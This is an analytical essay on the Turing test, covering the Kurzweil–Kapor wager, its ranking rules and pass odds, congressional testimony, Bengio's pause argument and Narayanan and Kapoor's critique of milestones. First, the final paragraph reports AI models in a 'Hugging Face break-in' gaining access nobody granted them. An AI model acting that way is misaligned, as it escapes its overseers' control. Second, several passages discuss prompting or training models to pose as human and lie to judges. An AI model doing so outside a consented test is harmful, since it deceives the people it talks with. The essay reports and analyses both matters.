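Speech seems to be harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken conversations correctly 73% of the time, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%. Machines may be getting better at passing on video. The American company Tavus tested its new model, Griffin-Lite, in one-minute video calls, and 26 of 54 people took it for a real person, according to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026). Its previous system had fooled only 2.4%. However, Tavus ran the test on its own product, and the calls were very short.

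Jones and Bergen suggest making the text version harder with conversations of an hour or more, expert judges, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. None of these experiments combined all four. An hour-long conversation would still be half as long as the interviews Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on for their bet.

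## The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002, Kurzweil and Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and agreed that the test would use two-hour interviews. It was the first bet on Long Bets, a public register run by the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. Stewart Brand started the register with the writer Kevin Kelly, who later told Kurzweil that the singularity always seems near. Wired reported at the time that Brand and Kelly wanted to improve predictions by attaching money and a public record to them, since people tend to remember only the few that come true.

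*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) lists Kapor as the predictor and Kurzweil as the challenger, because Kapor stated that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

### Kapor on experience

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) began by pointing out that the judge can ask about any subject, including art, science, friendship and unusual connections between them. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning *Jeopardy!*, because both mostly reward remembering facts. He doubted that a computer could match human imagination, and thought that computers look smarter to people who have a low opinion of human beings.

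Kapor's main argument was that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, so it can't have had the experiences that people talk about. People perceive and act on their surroundings through their bodies, and their feelings shape what they are able to think. He thought a smart judge who was determined to expose the machine could do so by asking about these experiences.

Kurzweil expected a machine to acquire its knowledge largely by reading. Kapor replied that people learn mainly by doing things, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down or could fully put it into words. A machine that had read a whole library would therefore know a great deal but still have obvious gaps, and Kapor saw the problem as "what the computer does not know and cannot know".

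Kapor also distrusted the comparison between brains and computers, which he expected to become as outdated as the earlier comparison between the brain and a telephone switchboard. Nobody knew whether mental activity was only information processing, or how far it depended on the hormones that regulate emotion. AI also had a history of false starts. In the 1980s, investors funded companies that built expert systems, programs meant to match specialists in their fields, and many of the companies failed when the programs proved fragile.

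Later experiments count against much of Kapor's argument. Questions about human experience did little to expose the models in Jones and Bergen's short tests, so writing evidently preserves more tacit knowledge than he supposed. But he may still be right about some gaps. One model, for example, had trouble talking about fear while posing as a rock climber, and a two-hour interview leaves much more time to find such gaps.

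### Kurzweil on language, and his rejoinder

In his essay, published alongside Kapor's, Kurzweil credited Turing with seeing that written language can represent human-level thinking. People jump from one subject to another when they talk, so a judge can quickly reach any part of human knowledge, as well as a candidate's personal history and feelings. Kurzweil concluded that, if the judge was competent, "no set of tricks or simpler algorithms" could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence.

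Kurzweil contrasted the full Turing test with "narrow" versions that computers had already passed. Garry Kasparov, for example, had said that the chess computer Deep Blue played like a human master.

Kurzweil partly agreed with Kapor about emotion. He called responding well to other people's emotions the most complex thing humans do, and the heart of the test. But he thought emotion was an ability of the brain like any other, so engineers could reproduce it. He set consciousness aside because no objective test can detect it, but he predicted that people would treat a machine that passed the Turing test as if it were conscious, partly because it would "get mad at us if we don't". He based his timeline on cheaper computing and better brain scans.

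Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument, and accepted that most experience doesn't come from books. He replied that machines would have real or virtual bodies, and would learn by dealing with people and by watching vast amounts of human interaction online. He also shared Kapor's low opinion of expert systems, and expected future machines to work by recognising patterns instead.

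Kurzweil then pointed out a difficulty for his own side. A machine has no human past, so it has to invent one and keep it consistent, which is hard even for people. He concluded that a machine would "need to surpass native human intelligence" to pass, and said this was what he was betting on.

If a machine has to be better than a person to pass the test, human-level AI should come first, possibly by several years. That is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's use of 2029 for both, and it means Kapor could win the bet even if Kurzweil were right about human-level AI. In short tests, the order has been the opposite. GPT-4.5 beat people in five-minute chats when it was still far from able to do most of their jobs.

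### The rules

In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules he and Kapor had devised. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent his views.

The committee picks three judges and three human foils whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the three foils and one computer by text for two hours apiece, which takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer all try to seem as human as possible and may invent their life stories.

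Afterwards, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes only if at least two of the three judges label it human and its median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two foils.

Some of the definitions seem odd now. The rules define a "Human" as a person, by the standards of 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through an implant or an external computer. Many people now consult chatbots every day, and the committee will have to decide whether that disqualifies them. The definition also seems to bar judges from asking an AI for help. That could matter a good deal, because GPT-5 was much better than people at telling human answers from machine ones in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

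The rules set no qualifications for the judges, though both essays assume good judges. The rules also leave the committee to write the computer's instructions. Those instructions could decide the bet, because a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score in Jones and Bergen's experiments. The committee's main duty is to prevent cheating, and Kapor's side might call a supplied persona cheating. Kurzweil's side could answer that the rules already allow fictional histories.

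### Why a perfect imitator could fail

Passing the ranking test is harder than it sounds. Suppose that the judges rank the candidates like this:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median rank of 2 beats only foil C's, so it fails even if two judges called it human. All three might have done so, since each ranked it above a real person. If judge 1 had swapped the computer with foil B, the computer's median would be 3 and foil B's would be 2, and the computer would pass the ranking test.

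Now suppose that a machine imitates people perfectly, so the judges can only rank the four candidates at random. Each judge has 24 possible orders to choose from, which makes 13,824 combinations for the three. The machine's median is 3 or 4 in half of these, and it then always passes. A median of 1 always fails. A median of 2 passes only if no more than one foil has a higher median, which happens in another sixteenth of the combinations. The chance of passing is therefore:

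1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, or about 56%

A perfect imitator would fail the ranking test in 44% of single trials, as would a fourth real person in the computer's place. A machine that seemed more human than the foils, as GPT-4.5 did in the short tests, would fail less often.

With odds like these, the result depends heavily on how the committee combines the trials. The published rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. The table compares the perfect imitator with a flawed one that each judge ranks last half the time, twice as often as chance, and otherwise places at random. Its figures are for independent trials in which each judge labels only the last-ranked candidate a machine.

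| Trials the computer must pass | Perfect imitator wins | Flawed imitator wins |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18% | 3% |
| Two of three | 59% | 22% |
| Any one of three | 92% | 66% |

If the computer had to pass all three trials, Kapor would usually win even against a flawless machine. Requiring only one pass would probably let Kurzweil win with a machine that judges often catch. The committee should choose a method before the interviews start, because afterwards each side will know which one favours it. More trials would also help, since three are too few to tell the two machines apart reliably under any of these methods.

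A perfect imitator could also fail the other half of the test. In Jones and Bergen's two-party tests, judges called real people human only about two-thirds of the time. If the bet's judges are equally suspicious, a perfect imitator will fail to convince at least two of the three in about a quarter of trials.

### How the bet differs from the experiments

| | Jones and Bergen's three-party tests | The bet |
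|---|---|---|
| Interview time | 5 or 15 minutes, shared by two players | 2 hours for each candidate |
| Candidates | One machine, one person | One machine, three people |
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Three people the committee chooses |
| Verdicts | 141 on GPT-4.5 without a persona, for example | 3 in each trial, at least 9 in a session |

In a five-minute game, the judge had about two and a half minutes with each player, and in a fifteen-minute game about seven and a half. The bet allows 48 times as much time per player as the five-minute game and 16 times as much as the fifteen-minute game.

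A judge in the five-minute games typically sent about four messages. At that pace, a judge would send about 96 in a two-hour interview. By Shieber's formula, a machine with large gaps has up to a 78% chance of getting through four random questions by luck, but at most about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 96.

Judges don't ask random questions, though, and extra time helps only if they use it well. The experiments so far show little sign that they do. A two-hour interview would also test whether a model can keep an invented life story consistent, the difficulty Kurzweil raised in his rejoinder.

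The bet will produce very few verdicts, all from judges the committee has selected, which is a statistical weakness the experiments avoid. One unusually trusting judge among three could change the outcome of a trial. However, each verdict will rest on much more evidence than a verdict in the experiments.

### Whether anyone would build a machine that lies

To pass under these rules, a model must pretend to be human for six hours in each trial, two with each judge. It must invent a childhood and a job, claim ignorance on questions it could answer, and avoid writing too quickly or too cleanly.

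Some people think the bet will depend on whether anyone trains an AI to pose as human. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market where people bet play money on the year an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, one trader argued that leading companies constrain their models so they don't appear human. On this view, an AI might not pass until years after it becomes technically possible, because someone would first have to build a less restricted model. Another trader predicted that nobody would train an AI to lie as much as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter".

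Judging by the experiments, this is less of an obstacle than the traders suppose. Jones and Bergen needed to give the models only written instructions, not special training in deceit. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a judge who was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was human because of its "human vibes".

The companies don't have to cooperate either. Whoever calls for a session provides the computer, which can be any combination of hardware and software. Kurzweil could take a model that anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's LLaMa, and train it to play one character very well. He wouldn't need one of the best commercial models, which might refuse to keep lying to a judge who sincerely asked whether they were human.

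The case would be harder if every available model refused or gave itself away by being too clever. Under the rules, Kapor would win, and one trader thought this would be fair because Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person, not just how hard it is to be intelligent. Kurzweil would have some grounds to object, because the rules can change if they conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. But both men must agree to the change, or the committee must decide if one of them is unavailable.

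### Forecasts of strict tests

Forecasters have been fairly confident that Kurzweil will win. Barnett (2020) asked *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and in late October 2025 the 525 participants put the chance of this at 85%. That was before the much stronger models of 2026, so the figure is out of date as a view of what AI can do.

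Play-money traders were less sure. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. That November, a related market listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52%. The July market resolves in Kurzweil's favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so its traders had to consider how the test would be organised and what the committee would choose, as well as how capable the machine would be.

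Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a stricter test. "Adversarial" means the judges do their best to identify the machine and the foils do their best to prove they are human. One Manifold trader took such a test to involve AI experts as judges, foils with science doctorates, and interviews lasting hours.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Middle half of the range | Median |
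|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 171 | July 2026 to November 2033 | 7 February 2029 |
| October 2025 | 175 | November 2026 to October 2033 | 10 May 2029 |

The median barely moved during a year of rapid progress. Metaculus had gained only four forecasters since February, so many of the predictions were probably old. The October range implies a 50% to 75% chance that a machine will pass by the end of 2029, lower than the 85% for the bet. The two forecasts are consistent if people expect the bet's committee to choose easier judges than the stricter test requires.

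Other forecasting questions use the Loebner contest's silver medal, which was offered for passing a text-only test and which no program ever won. The test is one of four conditions in a Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters and a community estimate of 60%. By December 2024, Metaculus had closed that question to new predictions but had not resolved it.

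### Where the bet stands

By December 2026, there had been no public report of a session under the bet's rules, and neither man appeared to have conceded. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil said that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done", but he didn't mention the bet.

Kurzweil could ask for a session now. He or another committee member would have to provide or raise the money, and the Long Now Foundation can refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. He has good reason to try early, since one success would win him the bet and a failed early session wouldn't lose it. One Manifold trader thought the bet would most likely end in a concession. Kapor might decide, for example, that AI could obviously pass, even if nobody had built a model that would pretend to be human.

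## How the date and the test have entered politics

Witnesses at US congressional hearings in 2003 and 2025 gave lawmakers Kurzweil's 2029 date, or one close to it, as the time when machines would match or surpass people. Nobody mentioned the Turing test in either exchange. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made the clearest political use of the test in April 2023, when he supported a pause in AI development, arguing that machines could already pass it. Representative Brad Sherman connected the dates to the test by recalling the 2003 estimates as a forecast of when a machine would pass it. People who used the dates wanted different things from government, and Kurzweil used his timetable to argue against broad restrictions.

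### The 2003 hearing on nanotechnology

In April 2003, the House Science Committee held a hearing on a bill to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. By then, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species, and Michael Crichton had published *Prey* (2002), a novel about swarms of predatory microscopic robots. At the hearing, the chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, asked for humility because Congress had a poor record of predicting what technology would do (House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003).

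Kurzweil testified first. He told the committee that electronic and mechanical parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. At that rate, a part one micrometre across in 2003 would measure about 32 nanometres in 2023, well below the 100-nanometre limit in some definitions of nanotechnology. In his written statement, he added that computers of that era would have more capacity than a human brain, and that researchers would be completing the brain's reverse engineering.

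Joy had proposed that scientists give up research in the most dangerous fields. Kurzweil replied that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so a government could stop it only by stopping nearly all technology. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. But he accepted narrow limits, such as an agreement not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

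Kurzweil wanted to speed up work on defences. He considered engineered viruses the nearest danger and asked for more money for antiviral drugs and quicker approval of them. He thought defences against self-replicating nanomachines could wait, because he didn't expect to need them until the late 2010s. He also recommended spending 3 to 5% of the nanotechnology budget on ethical, legal and social questions, as the Human Genome Project had done.

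The other witnesses were less interested in timetables. In his written statement, Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, called it a "clever ploy" to announce that a change is inevitable, because people who have only just heard about it then seem to have no say. He wanted Congress to set up panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, to hear evidence and give advice.

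Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, thought imaginary robots were distracting people from nanoparticles already in use. Sunscreens contained nanoscale ceramics, and nobody knew whether these were harmful. She guessed that less than 1% of the nearly $1 billion planned for nanotechnology that year would go to studying its effects on society and the environment.

Sherman, a California Democrat, was the member most concerned about machine intelligence. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and compared the situation to the early history of nuclear weapons. He said less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need for a system to stop the weapons from spreading. He then asked each witness how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence that surpassed any known human's.

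| Witness | Answer | Year this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 26 years | 2029 |
| Vicki Colvin | 45 years | 2048 |
| Langdon Winner | "I hope never" | none |
| Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

These were not careful forecasts. Sherman had run out of time and told the witnesses to shout out a number, joking that it should be too far off for anyone to hold them to it. Peterson said she was surprised that the question had come up. Colvin later told the committee that technology forecasting was "a dangerous game" and that, as a scientist, she felt uncomfortable playing it. Kurzweil gave the date he had been publishing since 1999.

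The exchange also showed that people can agree on a date and still disagree about what to do. Winner thought the public would be distressed to learn that research might produce a successor to the human species, and asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil expected such machines within 26 years but did not expect a successor species. He pointed out that some people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, and predicted that people would keep extending themselves in the same way.

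### What went into the nanotechnology act

The bill that Boehlert and his colleagues introduced in February 2003 called for research on "societal and ethical concerns" but did not mention AI. Congress later added examples of the concerns that the federal programme must consider, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". President George W. Bush signed the final version, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, that December.

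That wording is close to Sherman's question. The act also ordered a study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, covering subjects including self-replicating machines, defensive technologies and artificial intelligence, all of which Kurzweil had discussed. It lists Winner's citizens' panels as one way to consult the public. Peterson had asked for an independent review of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and Congress ordered a study of that too. The act clearly resembles the testimony, though the witnesses weren't the only influence on the text, which both chambers revised.

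So federal law included a question about superhuman AI twenty years before most politicians took any interest in the subject. It had little practical effect. Officials had to consider the issue, but the act set no deadline and did not say what should happen if such an AI was close to being built. It also covered AI only as a possible product of nanotechnology. Kurzweil told the committee that by some definitions ordinary electronics already counted as nanotechnology, so the wording might cover the chips that run today's language models. But the act was about funding research, and it gave nobody power over the companies that build AI.

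### How Sherman remembered the estimates

Sherman later gave a speech on the subject, "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species", at a healthcare technology conference (Sherman, 2007, *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*), and he updated the text in 2013. In May 2019 he submitted a statement with the same title to the House Science Committee (Sherman, 2019, *Engineered Intelligence*). Both versions open with Peterson's remark that a picture of the future that doesn't look like science fiction is sure to be wrong. She had said much the same in 2003, right after giving her estimate of 25 to 30 years.

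According to the 2019 statement, the expert consensus at the 2003 hearing was that a machine would pass the Turing test in about 25 years, but the transcript doesn't support this.

The panelists did not agree on a date. Peterson's range included Kurzweil's date, but Colvin's estimate was nearly twenty years later, and Winner declined to give one. "About 25 years" describes only the two earliest answers, and the difference between 2028 and 2048 is considerable for a legislator.

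The witnesses were also answering Sherman's question about an intelligence greater than any known human's, which is a much higher standard than Turing's. The closest anyone came to mentioning the test was in Kurzweil's written statement, where he said his first book ended with machine intelligence "becoming indistinguishable from its human progenitors".

The substitution does little harm in Kurzweil's case, because he used 2029 for both events and had written a year earlier, in his debate with Kapor, that a machine would have to surpass native human intelligence to pass the test. But nothing Colvin or Peterson said at the hearing suggests that they saw the two as equivalent. By attaching their numbers to the Turing test, Sherman gave Kurzweil's prediction the backing of a panel that had never discussed it.

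He doesn't seem to have treated the estimate as a deadline either. In April 2023 Sherman (2023), in *Issues of the Day*, told the House that engineered intelligence was an issue that "will not affect us until the second half of this century", although twenty-five years from the 2003 hearing would be 2028. The two statements are compatible if he thought a new species would emerge decades after a machine passed the test, and he did expect AI to have dramatic effects sooner. The action he had in mind in 2003 was also modest. He wanted about 5% of the nanotechnology budget to be spent on research into its effects on society.

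### Bengio's argument for a pause

Earlier that month, Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, had said that machines could already pass the Turing test. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He explained why in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*.

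He described the most advanced existing systems as "those that currently pass the Turing test", meaning they could trick a person into believing they were talking to another human. He called this a critical threshold. People could use such systems to spread disinformation and manipulate public opinion, and whoever controlled them could gain too much power for a democracy to tolerate. Competition had also intensified since the release of ChatGPT, and he feared companies would give up their caution and openness. Laws take years to pass, so he wanted governments to start at once.

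In this argument, the test matters because Bengio was worried about impersonation, and a machine that can pass for a person is dangerous in that respect even if it understands nothing. He said that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. The more likely danger was what people with bad intentions, or people who didn't know what they were doing, might do with it and its successors.

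Bengio's statement that these systems passed the test was stronger than the later evidence for GPT-4 supported. In Jones and Bergen's two-party tests, judges could still tell GPT-4 from real people to some extent. Bengio didn't cite a trial or say which version of the test he meant. But his concern about impersonation doesn't depend on a formal pass, because a machine that fooled people only some of the time could still do a lot of damage.

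Bengio saw only a slim hope that the letter would persuade the companies, but he thought it was worth starting a public discussion. He suspected that many people inside the companies would welcome rules that applied equally to their competitors. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. His longer-term proposals included public funding for AI in neglected areas such as health and climate research, and international treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

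In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for his July 2023 appearance before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, Bengio (2023) said that science had reached the milestone Turing proposed in 1950. He wrote that ChatGPT "can feel human to many of us", but that human-level AI had not arrived, and he thought that systems still lacked some aspects of reasoning.

The milestone now served as evidence about when human-level AI might arrive. Bengio said that the sudden improvement had surprised him and many other experts. He had previously expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but he now expected it to take between a few years and a couple of decades. He worried most about the early end of that range. If human-level AI arrived within five years, by mid-2028, scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably not be ready, because they would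 need much longer to deal with the threats.

This reasoning resembles Kurzweil's more than the April argument does, since it moves from the Turing test to human-level AI and then to machines that surpass people. But Bengio did not use Kurzweil's dates or price curves, and he gave a range of about twenty years, not a single year. He had also become more worried about long-term dangers. In April he had written that distant risks were uncertain and should not draw attention away from harm to people alive now. In July he told the senators that humans could lose control of an AI in as little as a few years.

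His requests had grown accordingly:

- faster national and international regulation, with the strictest scrutiny for the most severe risks;
- much more research on AI safety and governance;
- work on countermeasures against dangerous AI systems, in several highly secure laboratories under the oversight of more than one country.

He compared the effort required to the space programme and the development of nuclear technology.

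The companies did not pause. In September 2023, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system for developers of advanced models, but Congress did not enact it.

The Washington Times (2024) later reported that John Beieler, the chief AI officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wanted a better way to distinguish people from machines. The newspaper described the Turing test as the framework that computer scientists had relied on for more than fifty years. Beieler's concern about impersonation also related to the test, not to a predicted date.

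### The 2025 hearing on the future of AI

Kurzweil's date came up in Congress again on 17 September 2025, at a hearing of a House Oversight subcommittee. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened by saying that some experts thought AGI "or the singularity" was a few years away, while others thought it was decades off, if it was possible at all. The transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025), shows that the three witnesses disagreed along the same lines.

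Samuel Hammond, the chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, had the shortest timeline. In his opening statement he asked the government to do four things:

- monitor the most advanced AI systems in real time, as a matter of national security;
- strengthen controls on the export of advanced chips, to keep China from overtaking the United States;
- advance research on how to control AI and understand its workings, while reviewing existing laws and improving cybersecurity;
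- consider radically new forms of government institution.

Hammond supported these requests with recent measurements from the research group METR, which had found that the length of the tasks AI agents could perform was doubling every four to seven months. GPT-5 could handle software tasks that took human engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings, taking 8 to 14 months, would extend that to a full working day. Hammond also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who expected AI to transform society as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027.

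Hammond brought up Kurzweil only after Mace asked him about the singularity, which she said Elon Musk expected as early as 2026. Hammond told her the word could mean either any point beyond which nobody can predict the future or the moment when AI systems can build their own successors. He thought 2026 was "pretty aggressive" but expected something like the second within the decade. Mace said people in the technology industry had told her it would take 1,000 or 2,000 days, which, counting from the hearing, meant between June 2028 and March 2031.

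Hammond then recalled that he had become interested in the subject as a boy, when he read Kurzweil's 1999 book, which predicted human-level AI by 2029. He said current trends suggested that Kurzweil had been "dead on". He leaned towards that date himself but did not mention the Turing test.

He had also made his requests, using METR's figures, before anybody mentioned Kurzweil, so they did not depend on the endorsement. The 2029 date gave lawmakers a memorable year and a forecaster who had apparently been right all along, but it added no evidence.

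A few minutes later in the hearing, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, told Hammond that Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026, although Hammond had just called that date aggressive. McGuire then asked the other two witnesses for their views. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution thought it would take longer because the idea was still rather hypothetical, and Kinsey Fabrizio, the president of the Consumer Technology Association, agreed with her. A panel had also failed to agree on a date when a member of Congress asked for one in 2003.

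Hammond's timeline mattered most to his argument about chips. He said that China had about as much AI talent as the United States and was adding far more electricity to its grid, so limited access to American chips was the main thing holding it back. Export controls delay a rival without permanently stopping it, and a delay of a few years is worth much more if the decisive period is about to begin. He told the members that the country needed to "buy time".

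He therefore opposed letting Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export limits. He also recommended the GAIN AI Act, a Senate bill that would let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese customers could, and called it the least Congress could do. Congress left the measure out of the annual defence bill that December. The same month, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China.

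Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, drew on older ideas about the Singularity when he read out I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine and the "intelligence explosion". He then asked Hammond for examples of AI improving itself. Hammond mentioned AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes algorithms and had improved on a mathematical result that had stood for decades. Burlison then argued that the United States needed more electricity to host the data centres. He didn't ask for any limits on systems like AlphaEvolve.

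### A pause that would outlast the date

Fabrizio wanted a different kind of pause from Bengio's. She asked Congress to suspend enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years while it wrote a single national framework to replace them. Her association represents more than 1,200 companies, most of them small or medium-sized. She said that state legislators had introduced over a thousand AI bills in 2025, and that small companies couldn't afford to comply with so many conflicting rules.

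A ten-year pause that began at the time of the hearing would have lasted until September 2035. If human-level AI arrived on Hammond's preferred date, in about the fourth year of the pause, states would be unable to enforce their own AI laws for roughly the next six. Congress could still regulate the technology at any time, but regulation would depend on it doing so. Nobody at the hearing compared the length of the pause with Hammond's forecast.

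Fabrizio gave no date for human-level AI, and most of her testimony was about products already on sale. The date hardly mattered for her purposes because she saw AI as another wave of technology, like electricity or the internet. Ten years to settle the rules is not unusual for such a technology, but it seems much longer to someone who expects machines to match people by 2029.

Turner Lee opposed the pause, though she was the most sceptical of the three about AGI. She said that since January, 38 states had enacted more than a hundred AI measures, and state attorneys general were trying to protect people from frauds such as voice cloning. She thought a national policy that overrode the states would be premature. Her argument was about harm already happening, so it would be just as strong if human-level AI were fifty years away.

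In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump pursued the moratorium's aim another way, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Kurzweil's own political dates

Kurzweil has made dated predictions about government as well as machines. The best known is about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. At the TED conference in 2018, he predicted that developed countries would have one by the early 2030s and the whole world by the end of that decade, and that people could live very well on it.

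The last part follows from his views on prices. He had told the Science Committee in 2003 that nanotechnology would let people make almost any product for "pennies per pound", and that physical goods would get cheaper very quickly, as software does. If he was right, a fairly small payment would buy a comfortable life. He had also said the technologies of the 2020s would offer an opportunity to overcome poverty, along with pollution, disease and ageing.

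His answer to unemployment was different then. In his written statement for the 2003 hearing, he said that automation had been eliminating low-skill jobs for two centuries while creating better-paid high-skill ones, and that people had kept up by investing more in education. By his figures, US spending per school pupil had risen tenfold over 120 years, after inflation. He did not mention a basic income.

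Besides cheap goods, a basic income needs votes from legislatures and money from taxpayers, which Kurzweil's price curves don't measure. Unlike Bengio and Hammond, who used their dates to press for action, he predicts a basic income rather than demanding that governments introduce one by a certain year.

By the 2025 hearing, the early 2030s were only five or six years away. Members asked repeatedly about unemployment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, described a job fair in his district full of recent computing graduates whom nobody would hire, although they had studied what adults had told them to study. Fabrizio recommended retraining and apprenticeships. Hammond replied that the federal government already ran 46 training programmes, which tended not to work very well, so he preferred to make it easier for people to enter new occupations without extra qualifications. No member or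 witness proposed a basic income.

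## Whether the test is a sound trigger for policy

A policy trigger is an event or measured capability that is supposed to prompt government action. The Turing test is a poor trigger for most policies because people can't agree on what counts as a pass, and a pass doesn't show which dangers have arrived. Laws against machines that pose as people are the exception, since the test measures almost exactly what those laws try to prevent. However, legislators have enacted such laws without waiting for a machine to pass.

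### The case for a milestone

The public already knows the Turing test. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported in The Week that two language models had convinced people they were human, and its headline needed no explanation. By contrast, few voters could say what a score on a hacking benchmark means. A politician who wants support for a law needs an event that people recognise, which is partly why Sherman and Bengio both cited the test.

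A milestone also lets a legislature agree on its response in advance. Legislators can pass a law that takes effect only when the milestone is reached, even if they disagree about when that will happen.

The best argument against waiting for the test is that legislation takes years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rule on chatbots began to apply in August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal. If the Commission had waited for Jones and Bergen's first three-party results in March 2025 and then moved at the same pace, the rule would have begun to apply in July 2030.

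The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were also due in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A government that waits until it is certain about AI will therefore act several years after that.

This supports starting early, but it doesn't show that the Turing test is the right signal. A legislature could start just as early by using a fixed date or another measurement.

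### Narayanan and Kapoor against thresholds

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive moment. Most of their argument about AGI applies equally to passing the Turing test.

"AGI Is Not a Milestone", by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had worked and it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace. If they are right, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give a government no reason to do anything it shouldn't already be doing.

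They also doubt that anyone could define the threshold. OpenAI defined AGI in 2018 as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but whether a system does so depends partly on what people allow it to do. An AI can't do everything a medical researcher does unless somebody lets it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to check, and the Turing test was one attempt to avoid this problem by judging behaviour. Definitions based on benchmark scores encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmark and badly elsewhere. Companies that have promised investors AGI also have a strong incentive to declare that they have reached it.

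Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power when discussing the danger of losing control. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, while power depends on what people give it access to, such as bank accounts, laboratories or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no level of capability forces humans to give up control.

The Hugging Face break-in complicates this argument, because the models used their capability to get access that nobody had given them. The distinction is still useful, but a capable enough system can acquire some power by itself.

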